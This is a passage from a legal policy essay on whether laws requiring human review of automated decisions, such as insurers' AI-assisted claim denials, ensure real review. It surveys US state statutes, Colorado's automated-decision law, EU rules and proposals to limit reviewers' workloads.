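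A clause about reviewing denials protects patients more obviously than a water contract protects one warehouse, so a patient might persuade a court that the parties meant to benefit her. But commercial contracts often state that only the parties can enforce them. In England and Wales, the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 lets outsiders enforce a term that benefits a group the contract identifies, such as policyholders, though the parties can exclude this right too.

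Patients may also be unable to enforce in court a legal review duty that a public agency copies into its vendor's contract. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), a county that ran clinics for the poor sued drug companies for charging more than their agreements with the federal government allowed. The Supreme Court rejected the suit because the agreements only repeated duties from a statute that the government was supposed to enforce.

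The patient has a better chance if she relies on promises made to her. The lawsuits against Cigna and UnitedHealth rely on the companies' documents, which said that clinicians would make the decisions. Consumer protection laws can also apply to a company that advertises human review and doesn't provide it. But these laws mostly hold a company to what it said, so an insurer can reduce its risk by promising less.

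### Clinicians and medical denials

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, sets a minimum standard that a contract can't lower. DLA Piper's *California implements new AI and software regulations for insurers* (2024) explains that only a licensed physician or health care professional may decide whether care is medically necessary, and that the law also covers insurers' contractors. The clinician has to consider the patient's history and circumstances and the recommendation of the patient's own doctor.

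Much of this was already law. According to the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), existing state law required competent clinicians to decide these requests and made a health plan's willful violation a crime. The California State Assembly's bill analysis lists the state's medical association as the bill's sponsor.

Arizona and Texas passed their own laws in 2025, and Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) lists seven more:

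| State law | In force | Rule on human decisions |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | January 2025 | A competent clinician decides medical necessity |
| Texas SB 815 | September 2025 | Software may not make a denial, "wholly or partly" |
| Washington SB 5395 | June 2026 | Only a licensed clinician may deny on medical grounds |
| Arizona HB 2175 | July 2026 | A medical director individually reviews each medical denial, using independent judgment |
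| Iowa HF 2635 | July 2026 | AI may do the initial review but can't be the sole basis for a medical denial |
| Alabama SB 63 | October 2026 | AI can't be the sole decision-maker |
| Colorado HB 1139 | January 2027 | A qualified professional reviews medical denials |
| Georgia SB 444 | January 2027 | AI can't be the sole basis for a coverage decision |
| Utah SB 319 | January 2027 | Reviewers of denials use independent medical judgment |
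| Illinois SB 3114 | January 2028 | A person makes or reviews each decision to pay a claim at a lower billing code |

A law against denials based "solely" on AI is easy to satisfy. If a clinician spends ten seconds on the stroke patient's draft denial and signs it, the insurer can argue that the decision wasn't based on AI alone. Arizona's wording is better because a doctor who signs 50 denials at once has not reviewed any of them individually. Colorado's HB 1139 also applies directly to private review companies, and the Colorado General Assembly's fiscal note describes the clinician's approval as "independent". The Texas ban might cover a denial that software drafts and a doctor adopts, depending on how regulators read "partly".

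None of these rules on who decides sets a minimum review time or a maximum caseload. Utah's law instead sets maximum times for decisions.

The state laws also leave out many patients. States generally can't regulate health plans that employers fund themselves, and more than 60% of American workers with employer coverage are in such plans. Federal rules require those plans to consult a qualified health professional when a member appeals a medical denial, but not before the initial denial. Medicare Advantage plans must have a physician or other suitable clinician review a medical denial before issuing it, but here too the rules don't specify how long the review should take.

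### Colorado's law on automated decisions

Colorado has a separate law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, for automated decisions about insurance, loans, housing, jobs and other important matters. It replaced the state's 2024 AI act, which never took effect. The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026). In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it.

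The law gives people a right to request meaningful human review after an adverse decision. The reviewer must have training, information about how the software works, and the authority to change the decision. The reviewer must also consider the available primary evidence and must not "default to the system output". This definition of meaningful review is one of the most detailed in any statute, but it doesn't cover the reviewer's time or workload.

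Several limits make the right much weaker:

- The company owes a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".
- The affected person can't sue under the law. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it.
- If the attorney general thinks a company can fix a violation, it gets 60 days to do so, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.
- Insurers that follow the state's separate rules on algorithms and outside data count as complying in their insurance business.
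- Health insurers, and vendors that handle medical records for them, are mostly exempt.

The stroke patient would therefore be protected by HB 1139, not by this law. The legislature also expected little enforcement work. It gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the department would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

The Colorado attorney general must add detailed rules by January 1. The draft published in August (Colorado Attorney General, 2026) would bar managers from steering the reviewer's decision and protect the reviewer from retaliation. The company would have to answer the request within 45 days and keep a written justification and timestamps of the review, which would make it easy to prove that a review took only 1.2 seconds.

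The draft does less to ensure that a company has enough reviewers. It makes "the availability of qualified reviewers" one factor in whether a review is commercially reasonable, so a lender that hired too few could cite the shortage as a reason not to review. But the lender would have to prove that a review was not commercially reasonable, and the draft presumes that one is reasonable when someone faces severe and irreversible loss of a basic need such as housing.

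Some details could also make reviews worse. The August draft forbids using automated decision-making technology to assist in the review, which might rule out a tool like the one that made law students in Los Angeles faster and more accurate. In another example, a store's software rejects a credit card application, and the reviewer only has to confirm that the software worked as intended, without looking at the underlying evidence. This seems hard to reconcile with the statute.

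Byte Back (2026), a law firm's blog, notes that the attorney general also asked how to divide responsibility between a company and a vendor that runs software for it. The draft's insurance example makes the insurer responsible for explaining a denial, even though an outside claims administrator made the decision. This default is sensible because the insurer chose the vendor and wrote the speed guarantee.

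The law voids one kind of contract term, a clause that would make someone else pay for a company's own discriminatory use of these systems. Holland & Knight (2026) says this calls for an immediate review of AI vendor contracts. A clause that left reviewers ten seconds per case would still be valid.

### European duties

The human oversight rules in the EU's AI Act were due to apply to most high-risk systems in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that May to delay them. The rules now apply from December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and public benefits, and from August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists the EU delay among the reasons Colorado rewrote its own law.

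The Act requires organizations that use high-risk AI to give their overseers "necessary support" as well as competence, training and authority. A regulator could reasonably read "support" to include enough time, but the Act doesn't say so. It does specify a minimum amount of review in most cases where AI is used to identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

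The Act also doesn't specifically list private insurers' decisions on claims as a high-risk use. It does list setting prices for health insurance, and decisions made for a public authority about public benefits and health services.

The GDPR already covers those decisions, and it gives affected people a right to sue for compensation, which a vendor contract usually doesn't. They can also complain to a regulator, which can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. So far, the largest penalties in this area, such as the Dutch fine against Uber, have been for missing review rather than hurried review. In 2021, Italy's regulator fined the delivery company Foodinho €2.6 million, partly because couriers had no proper way to get a person to reconsider the algorithm's decisions. The Amsterdam appeal court went further in its Uber ruling by rejecting a review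 that employees said they had carried out.

Since February 2026, UK law has let companies fully automate more kinds of decisions, provided that people can contest the result and ask for human intervention. Decisions based on health data still face tighter limits, so the change helps a retailer that automates refund refusals more than an insurer whose decisions rely on hospital records.

The EU's Platform Work Directive comes closest to regulating workload. It requires companies such as Uber to have "sufficient human resources" to oversee their automated systems, and to protect the overseers from dismissal or discipline for overriding a decision. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. If a worker asks for a review, the company has two weeks to reply. EU countries had until December 2, 2026 to put the directive into national law.

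"Sufficient" is vague, but it lets a regulator ask how many reviewers a company employs and how many cases they handle. A company with three reviewers for 10,000 suspensions a week would struggle to show that it has enough. However, the directive protects only people who work through platforms, and policyholders and customers have no equivalent protection.

### Does a duty without a workload rule produce signatures?

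Many states already required a doctor to make medical denials when Cigna's doctors were using its PxDx claim-review system to sign them in an average of 1.2 seconds each, and the requirement did little to protect patients.

Regulators also struggle to detect token review from outside. In 2018, California's insurance commissioner began investigating Aetna after a former medical director testified that he had never looked at patients' records himself when deciding whether to approve care. The testimony came from a patient's lawsuit, not a routine inspection.

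Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, made a more fundamental criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that restricted fully automated decisions, required human discretion or required "meaningful" human input. Green argued that all of them depend on people noticing when an algorithm is wrong, which research suggests they do badly. In his view, the policies therefore falsely reassure the public, make it easier to adopt faulty software, and shift the blame for its mistakes from the agency and the vendor to the employee who approved them.

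If Green is right, a longer review might only delay approval without changing the decision. The experiments on review time partly support him, since people with more time don't always become more skeptical of software. But patent examiners made different decisions when they had more time, and the law students in Los Angeles corrected most of their tool's wrong recommendations. Reviewers' performance seems to vary too much with the task and the design of the review to conclude that oversight fails in general.

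Green's proposal allows for this variation. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its planned oversight works, and face public scrutiny before going ahead. For a vendor, that could mean proving that reviewers catch errors at the speed the contract requires. Public scrutiny is harder to apply to private insurers, which don't normally need approval to choose a vendor.

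Other scholars accept much of the criticism but would keep the reviewer. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that people in automated systems do several jobs besides correcting errors, such as giving reasons, preserving dignity and slowing a process down. They want lawmakers to decide which job the person is there to do and regulate the whole system accordingly. Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), proposes designing oversight on the assumption that overseers may fail, so that others can check them.

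These replies are persuasive in the stroke patient's case. Even if the nurse catches few errors, the patient benefits from a person who can explain the denial and hear her objection. But a nurse with only ten seconds can't explain the denial or hear the objection either.

American law has limited reviewers' workload before. In 1987, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that some laboratories were rushing technicians through Pap smears, the slides used to screen for cervical cancer, and missing cancers as a result. Congress tightened the law the next year. Federal rules now limit a technician to 100 slides a day, spread over at least eight hours, or an average of 4.8 minutes each. Laboratories may not treat the limit as a performance target and must re-examine at least 10% of the cases found normal.

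The limit applies to the day's total, so a technician can still spend less time on easy slides and more on hard ones. An insurance version would be harder to write because a medical file might have three pages or 300. Regulators could set different limits for different kinds of request, or require each insurer to justify its own limit with tests.

### The case against detailed rules

Businesses object to the cost and the timing. AFSA (2026), a lenders' trade group, told Colorado that a company can't responsibly build a review operation with qualified, trained staff "in a matter of weeks", and asked for nine to twelve months after the final rules. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, wrote for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that the state had published no estimate of what compliance would cost. The attorney general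 offered to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw points out that this offer doesn't bind the attorney general later. It also does little for someone harmed by a careless review. The privacy group EPIC and two other organizations asked instead for stronger rules.

AFSA's complaint about timing is fair, because the rules may be final only days before they apply. The cost of longer reviews looks more manageable. Medicare Advantage insurers decided nearly 53 million requests in 2024 and denied roughly 4 million. If doctors spent six more minutes on each denial, at $5 a minute, insurers would pay about $120 million more a year, or a little over $2 per request, and would need the equivalent of about 220 more full-time doctors.

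A stronger objection, from Martin, Surani and colleagues (2024) in *The Spectrum of AI Integration*, is that laws should match safeguards to risk instead of triggering the same procedures whenever an agency uses AI. A tool that turns scanned forms into text shouldn't need the same oversight as one that decides claims. Delay is also dangerous. Before the pandemic, states paid 97% of unemployment benefits on time, but the share fell below 60% when applications surged. Human decisions were poor too, since nearly half of food-stamp denials in 2022 were wrong or lacked proper notice.

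Martin and colleagues' argument counts against blanket rules but not against rules for denials. They themselves put preliminary decisions and full automation at the risky end of their spectrum and recommend having people check random samples of the software's output.

The law could also make companies pay for wrong decisions and let them choose how to prevent errors. A vendor might then spend money on better software, a second reader or longer reviews, whichever prevented the most errors. Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) explains that liability works better when companies know more than regulators about preventing harm, and regulation works better when victims are unlikely to sue or companies can't pay.

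Vendors probably know more about review than regulators, but few patients challenge denials. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses care worth $14,650, and one in five such patients challenges the denial and wins. If the insurer owes the winners only the cost of their care, it pays an average of $2,930 per wrongful denial and keeps the other $11,720. It would continue to profit from wrongful denials unless the winners received at least five times the cost of their care.

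US law often prevents members of employer health plans from recovering compensation for harm caused by a coverage decision. In *Aetna Health v. Davila* (2004), two members sued under Texas law. One said he suffered severe internal bleeding after his plan made him try a cheaper painkiller, and the other said complications sent her back to the hospital after Cigna refused to cover a longer stay. The Supreme Court held that federal law blocked their claims. Members of these plans can generally recover only the benefit they should have received, and sometimes legal fees.

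Congress could allow larger awards, which would give insurers a reason to care how long their vendors' reviewers spend on a file. Until it does, liability is a weak substitute for a duty to review in the plans that cover most American workers. A rule on reviewers' workloads would protect patients who never sue, but only if regulators inspected staffing records and tested reviewers instead of counting signatures.
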